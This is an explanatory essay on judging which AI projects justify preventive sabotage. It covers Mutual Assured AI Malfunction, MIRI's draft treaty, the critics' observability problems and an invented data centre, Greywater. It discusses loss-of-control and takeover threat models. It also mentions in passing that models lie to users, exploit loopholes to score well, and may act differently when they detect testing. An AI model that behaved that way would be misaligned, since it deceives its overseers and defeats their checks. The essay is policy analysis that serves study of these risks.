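# Identifying which AI projects are dangerous enough to justify preemptive action

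## What it means to act preemptively against an AI project

An AI project is an organised effort by a state, company or small group to build or modify an AI system. Some writers on security and AI safety argue that if a project is dangerous enough, somebody should stop it before it succeeds. One well-known proposal, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), describes a world in which states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The sabotage could range from covertly spoiling a training run to physically wrecking a data centre.

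Anyone who intends to act preemptively against an AI project has to tell dangerous projects from harmless ones, usually from outside the project and often before the system that worries them exists.

### An invented data centre

Suppose a company builds a data centre called Greywater outside a mid-sized city and fills it with chips that have the combined computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100s. The H100 is an AI processor that went on sale in 2022, and analysts now use it as a unit of computing power. A newer chip that calculates twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents. One H100 performs at most about $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations a second at the precision developers commonly use. Each operation is a FLOP, and training runs are usually measured by the total number of FLOP they use.

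Training is the process that produces the model. A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which start out random. Computers run text through the model, compare its guess at the next word with the actual word, and adjust every parameter slightly so that the guess would have been better. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Engineers don't write the model's abilities or goals by hand, which is why people worry about alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals its developers and overseers intend.

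If Greywater's chips run for ninety days (about $7.8 \times 10^6$ seconds) at 35% of their top speed, the run comes to

$$10^5 \times 10^{15} \times 0.35 \times 7.8 \times 10^6 \approx 2.7 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP.}$$

Each H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so the site draws about 140 megawatts the whole time, which makes it hard to hide.

Afterwards the company fine-tunes the model, training it further on a comparatively small amount of data so that it follows instructions or writes better code, for example. Suppose this takes a thousandth of the computation used in the original training. All of Greywater could do it in a little over two hours, or a hundred chips in a back room could do it in ninety days. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal with so little computation because the abilities are already there, and it mostly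 changes which of them the model uses and when. The amount of computation is therefore a decent guide to where a large model came from, but it can't reliably show how someone changed it later.

### Striking first and striking early

Writers on war distinguish preemptive attacks from preventive ones. According to RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, a state attacks preemptively when it thinks an enemy attack is about to come and prefers to strike first. It attacks preventively when it faces a growing threat and would rather fight now than later, when the enemy will be stronger. The standard example of preemption is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, after Egypt had massed its forces on the border. Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive.

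The classic statement of imminence is the Caroline test. In 1837 a force from British-ruled Canada crossed the Niagara River at night, set fire to the *Caroline*, a steamboat that American sympathisers were using to supply Canadian rebels, and sent it over the falls. Britain called this self-defence. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that Britain would have to show that it had faced an "instant, overwhelming" necessity, with no other means and no time to deliberate, and that it had used no more force than that necessity justified.

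Lawyers also cut the scale more finely than strategists do. Deeks (2015), in *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, puts "anticipatory" self-defence at the near end, where a state is virtually certain who will attack, when and where. Next comes "pre-emptive" self-defence, against a particular course of action that the state expects to turn into an attack shortly. At the far end is "preventive" self-defence, against a serious threat whose time and place nobody can specify. Many states and scholars accept the near end and only a minority accept the far one. (The vocabulary is a muddle. RAND uses "anticipatory" for the whole range.)

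Nearly all proposed actions against AI projects are closer to prevention than to preemption. Three weeks into Greywater's training run, for example, no attack is imminent. Hendrycks and colleagues write of "preventive" sabotage, and the precedents they cite are also preventive: Bertrand Russell's proposal to strike the Soviet Union before it grew strong, and American deliberations in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme. Writers on AI nonetheless often use "preemption" for both preemptive and preventive action.

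The difference matters here because waiting produces evidence. Deeks, citing the legal scholar Matthew Waxman, notes that holding off until an attack is close reduces mistakes, since by then the adversary is more likely to have shown its real intentions. RAND adds that a distant attack is seldom inevitable, because a lot can happen in the meantime. For example, Greywater's owners might run out of money, or the model might be a disappointment.

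A state that waits too long can lose its chance to act. Thomas Oakley, a retired military lawyer writing in the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026), thinks lawyers have misread the Caroline test by focusing on imminence when Webster's word was necessity. On his reading, a state must show that an adversary has threatened or committed an armed attack or something tantamount to one, that the alternatives to force have failed or are impracticable, and that competent intelligence shows a response is needed now. This leaves room for a "last chance" strike on an adversary who will soon be out of reach. Oakley is not writing about AI, and a commercial data centre seems to me a poor fit for his "armed attack" condition.

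A company that trains a model has not threatened anyone with an armed attack. His requirement of competent intelligence still applies, though, and for Greywater it is the hardest one to meet.

An AI project may also give no warning sign as clear as troops massing on a border. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers how the United States and China might behave as either approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance across a wide variety of tasks. The report divides the approach into phases but warns that these could blur if AGI's arrival turns out to be "neither discrete nor observable". A government waiting for the last safe moment to act might not recognise it.

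### Who might act, and against what

In most of this literature, a single state acts on its own intelligence. A coalition could act instead, but its members would have to show one another their evidence. An international body could also act. Deeks notes that nobody disputes that preventive force is lawful when the UN Security Council authorises it, and on one view the Council works as a kind of jury for claims about threats. A government can also use inspectors and court orders against a project on its own soil.

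Writers on AI safety consider another candidate, an AI system already known to be aligned, which its overseers would use to find and stop projects whose systems may not be. Such a system might sift satellite images and question rival models faster than any agency could, but it would still have no inside access to Greywater. It is also a large assumption that the system is known to be aligned, because its overseers would first have to establish this about their own system, which is the same question they are trying to answer about other projects' systems.

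Greywater could be dangerous because it is misaligned, meaning that its system pursues goals the developers did not intend, whether or not they know it. It could also be dangerous because it is reckless, meaning that its developers take risks a careful developer would refuse. The two often go together, but a careful team can end up with a misaligned system, because training shapes goals only indirectly, and a reckless team can skip every test and still happen to build a system with the goals it intended. They also call for different evidence, since recklessness shows up in memos, schedules and resignations, while misalignment is a property of the model.

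Hendrycks and colleagues also worry that a state that builds a highly capable AI would threaten its rivals' survival even if it keeps control of the system. It might gain weapons that let it subdue others while nuclear deterrence still holds, or it might undo deterrence, for example by locating every missile submarine. Alignment would not reassure rivals, because the more reliably the system obeys its owners, the more rivals have to fear from those owners. CNAS is less certain of the threat, because a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power at a cost that compares well with other options, and sometimes that would not work.

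### What different people could know about Greywater

Evidence about a project falls into four kinds: scale (chips, power and money), capability (what the system can do), conduct (how the developer behaves) and alignment (what the system is trying to do).

An analyst can estimate a site's scale from satellite images, which show the roof, the cooling equipment, the substation and the pace of construction. These help the analyst estimate the power supply and, from that, the number of chips, though only very roughly because newer chips do more work per watt. The images do not show what the chips are doing. Greywater would look much the same whether it were training a new model or answering millions of people's questions with an old one.

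When a company sells access to one of its models, anyone with an account can learn about some of the company's capabilities by testing the model on problems in chemistry or programming. This is black-box access, meaning the customer can question the model but cannot inspect its parameters or its training. The company may also have a stronger model that it has not released.

A project's scale does not closely match its capability, either. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, and claimed to have trained it for $6 million when American companies were spending tens of millions. Ranking projects by budget would probably have put it well down the list. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, yet China's best models score about as well as American models did six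 and a half months earlier. 80,000 Hours attributes part of this to American help, so the comparison does not show that chips are unimportant, but it does show that judging a country by its chip count can badly misjudge how far behind it is.

An employee can observe a company's conduct from the inside. She may know that managers cut a safety test short to meet a launch date, or that they delayed the launch for a month to finish it. She may also know what the unreleased model can do. But she sees only her own team's part of the company, and outsiders who hear from her have to decide how much to trust her.

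The nuclear cases show how much a target's conduct can matter. Iraq built Osirak in the open and let international inspectors visit, and when Israel bombed it, other states strongly condemned the attack. In 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building in secret, with suspected North Korean help, and hardly any state objected. Deeks thinks the factual differences don't fully explain the change in reaction, and suggests that states may have changed their views about unpredictable governments having nuclear weapons. Even so, the secrecy probably counted against Syria. Secrecy is a less useful sign in Greywater's case, because companies routinely keep secrets from their competitors.

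The developer has everything the others have, plus white-box access, so its staff can inspect the model's parameters, its training data and the record of every test. But a model that behaves well in every test might behave differently once it has more freedom, particularly if it can recognise that it is being tested. Unlike the builders of a secret reactor, who know what it is for, the developer may therefore not know whether its model is aligned, and a spy who copied every file at Greywater would learn only what the developer knows.

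### Two ways to be wrong

A false alarm is a harmless project judged dangerous. For example, a rival state might decide from the satellite images that Greywater is training an intolerably dangerous model, and sabotage it, when the building was only running a customer-service chatbot. A missed threat is a dangerous project that observers judged harmless or never noticed. The rival might watch Greywater closely while a small team elsewhere in the city fine-tunes a model it downloaded for free and produces something much more dangerous.

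With the same evidence, an actor that wants to miss fewer dangerous projects will usually have to flag more harmless ones, and vice versa. If it treats every site above 50 megawatts as a threat, it will miss few large projects but constantly raise false alarms. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how rare dangerous projects are and how much harm each error does. False alarms are also hard to learn from, because once saboteurs have wrecked Greywater's training run, nobody will find out what the finished model would have done.

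Hendrycks and colleagues think states can detect destabilising projects through intelligence, and that the threat of sabotage already shapes how the leading AI powers deal with each other. They class preparing cyberattacks on data centres as a "tame" technical task, but surveilling rival projects and deciding which thresholds should trigger a response as "wicked" problems, which are open-ended and have no clear criteria for success. CNAS asks the US government to develop a way to track both the inputs to AGI and how frontier systems perform, and to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China.

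Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI security firm Gladstone AI, is more doubtful about the evidence. He told Shapira, in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that the technology to verify with confidence that China had stopped does not exist today. His standard is demanding, since confirming that a country has stopped means ruling out undiscovered sites, whereas a case against Greywater needs evidence about Greywater alone. But that evidence would consist of a roof, an estimate of the power supply, a public chatbot and perhaps a leak or two. The disagreement is over whether signals like these are good enough to act on.

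## The case for acting on scale and self-improvement, whatever the system's alignment

Some writers think an analyst can tell that a rival's AI project is dangerous without inspecting its system. If every project of a certain kind threatens outsiders whether or not its system is aligned, the analyst only has to recognise that kind of project. The analyst would first sort projects by size, then check whether AI systems had taken over the work of designing their successors.

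Two groups hold this view for different reasons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a state that builds superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) endangers its rivals whether or not it keeps control of it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, thinks nobody could keep control of a superintelligence with today's methods, so any project that gets far enough endangers everyone, including its own builders.

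### Why either outcome would alarm a rival

Hendrycks and colleagues consider a state watching a rival approach superintelligence. If the rival loses control of the system, the system may threaten everyone's survival. If the rival keeps control, it can use the system to subdue the watching state. The watching state has a reason to stop the project in both cases, so it doesn't need to settle whether the system is aligned.

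Both halves of this argument depend on an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do fully autonomous AI research and build their own successors. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives the example of one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times and working around the clock. On paper, that equals a million human researchers. The argument doesn't depend on progress speeding up nearly that much, since even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

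They give several reasons why the builder might lose control. Safeguards on current systems are only partly reliable, each new generation would bring problems that the last one didn't have, and nobody can test the later stages at full scale without running the risk they want to study. They conclude that losing control is highly likely in a "full-throttle" recursion, but they are more hopeful about a slow one.

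If the builder keeps control, the same speed becomes the threat, because the builder could invent and field new weapons faster than anyone could counter them. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, adds that promises wouldn't help. Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

Two of those critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubt that one state could get so far ahead, given that American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one, and they quote the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI on how AI might speed up AI research. The quotations are good evidence of the companies' plans but much weaker evidence that those plans will work. The reply depends mostly on the idea that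 no government should stake its security on the companies being wrong.

### What a rival is supposed to be able to see

The argument also requires that rivals notice such a project in time. Hendrycks and colleagues think they would, because frontier development needs enormous data centres and satellites can easily find undeclared ones. A state could try to bury a data centre, but they estimate that construction would then take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total.

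They rely on espionage to learn what happens inside AI companies. They write that spies could monitor most of these companies using only a previously unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone. Intelligence agencies could also follow the professional activities of a company's scientists.

Hendrycks and Khoja single out recursion, in which AI systems design the next model without human researchers, as clearly justifying disruption. At Greywater, the invented data centre, only messages, code or a person inside could reveal this, because it would not show up in satellite images.

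Hendrycks and colleagues accept that states must avoid sabotaging data centres that merely run consumer services. They propose using the threat of sabotage to obtain transparency, because an owner who fears for a harmless data centre has a reason to let rivals check it. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let one another's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments.

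They also suggest, speculatively, that an AI verifier could examine a data centre's code and commands on site and report only whether the owners were creating new destabilising models, so that no human inspector would see commercial or military secrets. Even a perfect verifier of this kind would report what the chips were doing and not whether the models were aligned, but the either-outcome argument doesn't require information about alignment.

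Hendrycks and Khoja think that if a state refuses such checks and hardens its project despite repeated warnings and mounting pressure, its rivals would have ample confirmation of its belligerent intentions. Such behavior is better evidence than ordinary company secrecy, but refusal can have innocent causes. A government might be doing unrelated military work on the same chips, or it might worry that an inspection would show a saboteur where the cooling pumps are. The second worry is hard to dismiss when the states asking to inspect have threatened to sabotage the project.

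Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues warn that poor intelligence could lead states to sabotage projects prematurely. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't help an analyst who has poor intelligence about Greywater and must decide whether to recommend sabotage.

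Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, consider a world much like MAIM and conclude that it stays stable only if states can see a lot of one another's projects. The projects would need enough security to keep stolen models away from terrorists, but not so much that foreign governments can't watch and sabotage them. Barnett and Scher think visibility is probably high now because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change.

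### Why MIRI treats every project above a limit as dangerous

MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction. They think this holds whether the builder is American or Chinese, careful or careless, so MIRI's argument doesn't depend on rivalry.

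MIRI's fullest account of what governments should do about this is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They give some reasons for expecting misalignment but don't attempt a full defence. No one can set a particular goal in a trained model by hand. Developers still can't stop their models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes to score well on tasks. Scher and colleagues expect the harder problems to appear only in systems so capable that people couldn't recover from a failure.

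The evidence about lying and loopholes shows that current training is unreliable. It doesn't show that every superintelligence would be misaligned, and many researchers give much lower odds. Scher and colleagues therefore fall back on the argument that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and that even this is unacceptable. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents who had published at top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. This argument is easier to accept than the book's claim, but it supports a different conclusion, because a 10% chance means extinction probably would not happen.

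The treaty would forbid training above a fixed amount of computation and require approval for smaller runs. Scher and colleagues would rather have limited what the finished systems could do, but they used computation because it can be measured before training, when nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities.

### How the draft treaty handles a suspected secret project

Suppose Greywater is in a member state, and its owners carry out their training run without approval, using about 270 times the computation that the draft allows. Under Article II, the other members would then assume that the owners were aiming at superintelligence. Nobody would have to prove the owners' intent or examine the model's goals. The draft's definition of superintelligence also covers any AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, whatever its goals.

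Evidence about Greywater could come from satellites, intercepted signals and whistleblowers, who would be offered asylum by treaty members. The treaty's technical body would pass everything it received to the United States and China, which would each run their own checks. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. They expect a determined intelligence agency to notice a large secret project, but they admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might go unnoticed.

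A member state would first raise its suspicions with Greywater's government, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge them and five days to explain. The accuser could then request a challenge inspection, for which the draft requires "credible information". An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would decide, and both would have to agree. Greywater's government would have to open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from other members could watch it and search vehicles as they left. Both the accuser and the accused would have to accept the inspectors, and no country would face more than twenty such inspections a year unless the Council changed the limit.

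Article XII of the draft covers "Protective Actions", which range from cyber operations to military strikes on AI hardware. A member state could take one if it had "credible evidence" that someone was doing, or was about to do, prohibited work aimed at superintelligence. Except in an emergency, it would have to try measures such as sanctions first. It would also have to publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and the Council would review the action afterwards. Scher and colleagues define twenty terms in Article II, but not "credible information" or "credible evidence".

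The arrangement makes it harder to inspect a site than to attack it. If the United States suspected a Chinese data centre, China could block an inspection by withholding its agreement. The United States could then attack on its own reading of the evidence, without asking the Council. The review afterwards would be a weak check, because the Council acts by consensus and either power could apparently block a finding against itself. On self-defence, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no agreement can prevent a state from taking the actions it thinks its security requires.

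Even so, the presumption in Article II makes the analyst's job much simpler. She asks whether Greywater's owners ran more computation than the treaty permits without approval, not what goals its model has or what the owners intend. Members would have agreed to this rule in advance, but Article XII would also allow them to act against states outside the treaty, which would not have agreed to it.

The presumption also depends on training being the dangerous part. Scher and colleagues thought in August 2025, more than a year ago, that running existing models did not obviously do much to bring superintelligence closer. If finished models can do a large share of AI research, a project could become dangerous without another big training run, and inspectors would have to check what the models were working on. Scher and colleagues expect that to be much harder, and perhaps impossible.

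### What intelligence would be enough

CNAS is less confident that a breakthrough would be catastrophic. Its *Superpowers and AGI* takes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as given for the sake of analysis, and considers four situations for the United States and China: both are pursuing it, one is on the cusp, one has it, or both have it. Large-scale misalignment or loss of control is one of five ways AGI might shift the balance of power, alongside economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities and political effects at home.

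The report also warns against reading too much into Chinese investment. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but in CNAS's view it is not the guiding goal for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and it may never be. An American analyst who assumed a large Chinese data centre was a bid for AGI could easily be wrong, since China might be using it to build and run useful but less capable systems.

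CNAS's proposed exercise on intervening against China is useful here because the decision about when to intervene depends largely on evidence. Officials would have to decide what intelligence would justify intervention, and agencies would learn before a crisis what they needed to collect. CNAS also recommends preparing to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, which amounts to planning for the possibility that nobody intervenes in time.

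### If some projects would be safe

The either-outcome argument leaves out a third possibility, in which a state builds a very capable system, keeps control of it and doesn't use it to dominate anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues sketch a similar case, in which the United States keeps control of a recursion that produces neither superintelligence nor a decisive weapon. Global power hardly shifts, although Beijing still treats the attempt as a severe escalation. In their conclusion they look forward to a slow recursion under multilateral supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreement on sharing the benefits.

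So the claim can't be that every such project is in fact dangerous. It has to be that outsiders can't pick out the safe ones in time, and that guessing wrong would be so costly that they should stop them all. Whether that follows depends on the numbers. Let $s$ be the chance that a project is safe in this sense, $L$ the loss if it isn't, and $C$ the cost of stopping it, including the risk of retaliation. Leaving aside the benefits that a safe project would have brought, stopping it is worthwhile when

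$$(1 - s)\,L > C.$$

If $L$ is 100 and $C$ is 20, a state should act even when the project has a 79% chance of being safe. The case for acting therefore holds even if many such projects are safe, as long as the harm from stopping one is small compared with the catastrophe. If sabotage might start a war and $C$ rises to 70, the state should act only when the chance that the project is safe is below 30%.

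But when some projects are safer than others, it helps to know which. Suppose $C$ is again 20, Greywater has a 90% chance of being safe, and another project has a 30% chance. A state that can't tell them apart has to treat each as having a 60% chance, so it stops both. If it can tell them apart, it stops only the second, because leaving Greywater alone has an expected loss of 10, compared with 20 for stopping it. Evidence about alignment has value whenever it could change what the state does.

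If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, every project that reaches superintelligence with present methods is misaligned, so $s$ is practically zero and there is nothing to find out about a particular project's alignment. The 10% fallback doesn't imply this, and because it is an estimate for AI as a whole, it doesn't give the danger of any single project.

A treaty can still make sense at those odds, because every member accepts the same limit and nobody has to use force if they all comply. A strike on one project is harder to justify, since it might start a war and would leave the other projects running. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A state that destroyed the leading project might gain a similarly short delay.

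The argument for setting alignment aside also depends on which country is judging the project. Russia might fear an American superintelligence whether or not the Americans controlled it. A close American ally would worry less about conquest and would object mainly because the Americans might lose control. Hendrycks and Khoja say that even allies would be gravely concerned about a recursion for this reason. That is plausible, but it means an ally can't ignore alignment when deciding whether to object.

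One way to make alignment evidence irrelevant again is to set the acceptable risk extremely low. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first nuclear test, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million, and they want the tolerance for losing control of AI to stay near that figure. Testing could hardly show that a project meets this limit. By a standard rule of thumb, $n$ independent trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Greywater's engineers would therefore need a million trials without a failure, each faithfully reproducing an intelligence recursion, and nobody can run even one such trial without taking the risk it is meant to measure.

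At that standard, no project could clear itself by testing, and a rival would lose little by ignoring the test results. The slow, supervised recursion would also fail unless its supervisors could show in some other way that the systems would stay under control. MIRI's proposal faces the same difficulty in deciding when to lift the ban. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions that include an alignment field that has solved such problems for several years, and an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence. Under either proposal, governments can act now without judging a system's alignment, but someone will have to judge it before anyone builds superintelligence.

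## The case that outsiders cannot know enough to act

Even if an analyst ignores alignment, she has to judge from outside how large a project is and whether AI systems have taken over its research. Several critics of MAIM doubt that she could do this reliably or in time. They expect that a state would sabotage harmless projects and miss dangerous ones if it acted on the evidence available to it.

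### Arnold's four problems

Jason Ross Arnold calls MAIM a compelling framework in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), but gives four reasons why he thinks states would see too little of each other's progress for it to work.

Chips and data centres are poor measures of AI progress. Arnold imagines American officials who notice China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is pulling ahead, when it is really preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. They could also underestimate China by missing a powerful new model architecture. DeepSeek's cheap model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Arnold wants agencies to track algorithms, architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data as closely as they track hardware. That is sensible advice, but algorithms are harder to observe. A better training algorithm might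 be a few hundred lines of code, which a satellite can't photograph the way it can photograph the cooling equipment at Greywater.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that a state can count its rival's planes and missiles but can't easily count its AI. Since tests of AI systems are also imprecise, two governments could look at the same systems and disagree about who is ahead.

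AI may also progress faster than outsiders can observe it. Suppose an agency needs six weeks to notice that Greywater's AI systems have started designing their own successors, four more to confirm it through a second source, and two for leaders to decide what to do. If the process takes a year, they have forty weeks left to act, but if it takes ten weeks, they decide two weeks after it has finished. Arnold mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "fast takeoff", which would last minutes, hours or days, and no intelligence agency could keep up with that. A government that fears one therefore has a reason to act on thin evidence.

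Frontier AI development is spread over many sites. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs developing frontier models, plus several in allied European countries, and some labs have more than one site. If an agency had a 90% chance of judging each of twelve labs correctly, and its mistakes were independent, its chance of judging all twelve correctly would be $0.9^{12}$, or about 28%. Many of those mistakes would be about labs too far behind to matter, but the agency would first have to know which labs those were.

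Arnold thinks China can, for now, learn about American AI projects more easily than the United States can learn about Chinese ones, because security at Western labs is lax. Chinese labs are probably much harder to infiltrate, and their government faces few restrictions on counterintelligence at home, although Chinese companies reveal something by publishing their models. Beijing might therefore know a good deal about an American Greywater while Washington knew little about a Chinese one.

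Finally, spying can escalate the rivalry. A spy who copies Greywater's training code to learn how advanced it is has also stolen what her own country needs to catch up, and the company's government can't tell which she intended. Each side would respond with more secrecy, so the governments that fear each other most would know the least about each other's projects. They might also spread false information, as in Arnold's example of China understating its progress to avoid sabotage. A company looking for investors has an incentive to overstate its progress, so an analyst would have to doubt high claims as well as low ones.

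### Whether there would be a moment to recognise

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warn that poor intelligence could lead to premature sabotage. They think it would be very difficult to know when a rival's project had reached the critical moment of danger. Each side would therefore watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and the researchers fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

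In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr explains why there might be no such moment. He expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps and to arrive in some fields well before others. Biology, for example, may be too complicated for a very intelligent system to transform quickly, and people would still have to validate its discoveries and manufacture the results. An analyst watching Greywater could correctly report every month that the model had improved, yet never have a reason to recommend acting that month. Mazarr finds it hard to imagine that such reports would be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

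Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrast AI development with a nuclear attack, which a state can usually see coming. An AI developer can advance in steps too small for any of them to provoke a response. It might also spread its training over many sites or move underground, making it harder to watch. Even if it worked in the open, a rival might be unable to judge what its system could do in an attack. Wildeford and Delaney also describe an alternative to accepting MAIM in which the United States makes its AI development difficult to understand, so that an enemy can't judge where or how to strike. They call this risky, but it means that some of outsiders' ignorance could be the result of policy.

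Arnold fears a breakthrough too sudden for anyone to catch, while Mazarr expects progress too gradual to contain a decisive moment. The analyst would fail in either case, but her failure would matter less if Mazarr is right, because rivals would have time to respond to what she missed.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney reviews the debate and considers AI progress that is neither so fast that it might blindside China nor so slow that the United States might never gain a decisive lead. Progress over months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave China almost powerless, mainly because he expects Chinese awareness of AI to grow a lot.

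He also lists ways China could be wrong. Influential people there seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models can scale to superintelligence, so China might watch an American project closely and still underestimate it. Following a project is also much easier than predicting what an unprecedented technology will do to the world.

### What leaders would believe

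The same difficulty affects decisions about war. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, assume rapid progress towards AGI and ask when a state might attack preventively. Across three scenarios, they judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

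In MAIM, a trailing state sabotages the leader, but they think the leader is more likely to attack a state that is catching up. The leader would presumably know better what to look for, having built such a system itself. But it would be looking for projects at an earlier stage than its own, and possibly smaller ones.

The newsletter Import AI reports the finding on whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics, makes a similar point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and other specialists in AI and security. He thinks stability depends on what leaders believe the technology can do, whether or not they are right. Even if AGI could never disarm a nuclear power in a first strike, a government might attack because it feared that its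 rival would soon be able to launch one.

So a government could have complete intelligence on Greywater and still sabotage it by mistake. The government's analysts might have the exact chip count, the model's test scores and a copy of the training plan, but they would also need to know what such a model lets its owner do, which they couldn't learn from more spying on Greywater.

### Hendrycks and Khoja's reply

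Hendrycks and Khoja respond to Arnold as they do to the RAND critics, by arguing that poor visibility would be a problem in any race to superintelligence. They expect escalation to be unavoidable if states don't cooperate. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM as a way to reduce these dangers. States would tell each other which developments they would not accept, begin with limited sabotage, and leave room to negotiate before escalating. States would also introduce verification, including checks on where chips are. In response to Arnold's worry about speed, Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have a recursion taking months to years to produce superintelligence. If it were faster, states could use the same transparency to enforce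 an earlier limit.

If governments are going to spy on AI companies and prepare cyberattacks anyway, MAIM should be compared with a race in which they know just as little and have agreed on nothing, and it looks better than that. The answer on speed is weaker because it relies on projections of something that has never happened.

Whether a government would have enough evidence in time depends on verification. Hendrycks and Khoja describe work on verification as early but promising. Arnold had already objected to relying on tools that might not exist until after AI has passed the critical thresholds.

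David Abecassis, a co-author of MIRI's draft treaty, argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections is circular, because a state needs the inspections to recognise the dangerous projects it is threatening to sabotage.

A state could escape the circle by threatening any project that refuses an inspection, since a refusal is easy to see. Greywater's owners would then face sabotage for refusing, even if the rival had no other evidence against them. Abecassis similarly concludes that the state would have to threaten things with no clear connection to dangerous AI. He would rather draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres, because outsiders can monitor those. He accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

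Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a threat can deter without being precise. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. But if someone shut down the American power grid, everyone would notice, and the only uncertainty would be how the United States would respond. At Greywater, the rival isn't sure what has happened inside the building. A vague threat might still make the owners more cautious, but if they carried on, the rival would have to decide whether to sabotage the project without knowing whether they had done anything dangerous.

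### Defences that work without identifying the project

Some sceptics would change what governments need to know. In the same collection as Mueller, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so telling them apart would mean prying into states' military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree to make military systems recognisable, for example with watermarks or distinct hardware. This would help an analyst tell whether Greywater was working for the army, but a purely commercial Greywater could still be running a recursion.

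Mazarr goes further and suggests a strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, that depends much less on telling projects apart. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would keep investing in AI so that it never fell decisively behind. Most importantly, the United States would prepare for AI-related harm in general by protecting critical infrastructure, greatly improving cybersecurity, training the public, and planning how to recover from disasters and run essential services when some systems have failed.

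A hospital that patches its software, keeps offline backups and practises working without its computers is better protected whether an attack comes from Greywater's model, a model that a small team modified in secret, or an ordinary criminal. Nobody has to work out beforehand which of them is dangerous. If no attack comes, the hospital has spent money on better backups, but nobody has bombed a data centre because of a mistaken prediction.

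In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose something similar for AI development itself. They draw on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and want the United States to deter conflict by making its AI industry and the systems around it more resilient.

Mazarr's strategy still includes gathering as much intelligence on Chinese AI as possible. The United States would use it to attribute attacks, spot signs of misuse or loss of control, and see which abilities were improving fastest. A wrong estimate would do less harm if it led officials to strengthen the wrong defences than if it led them to start a war.

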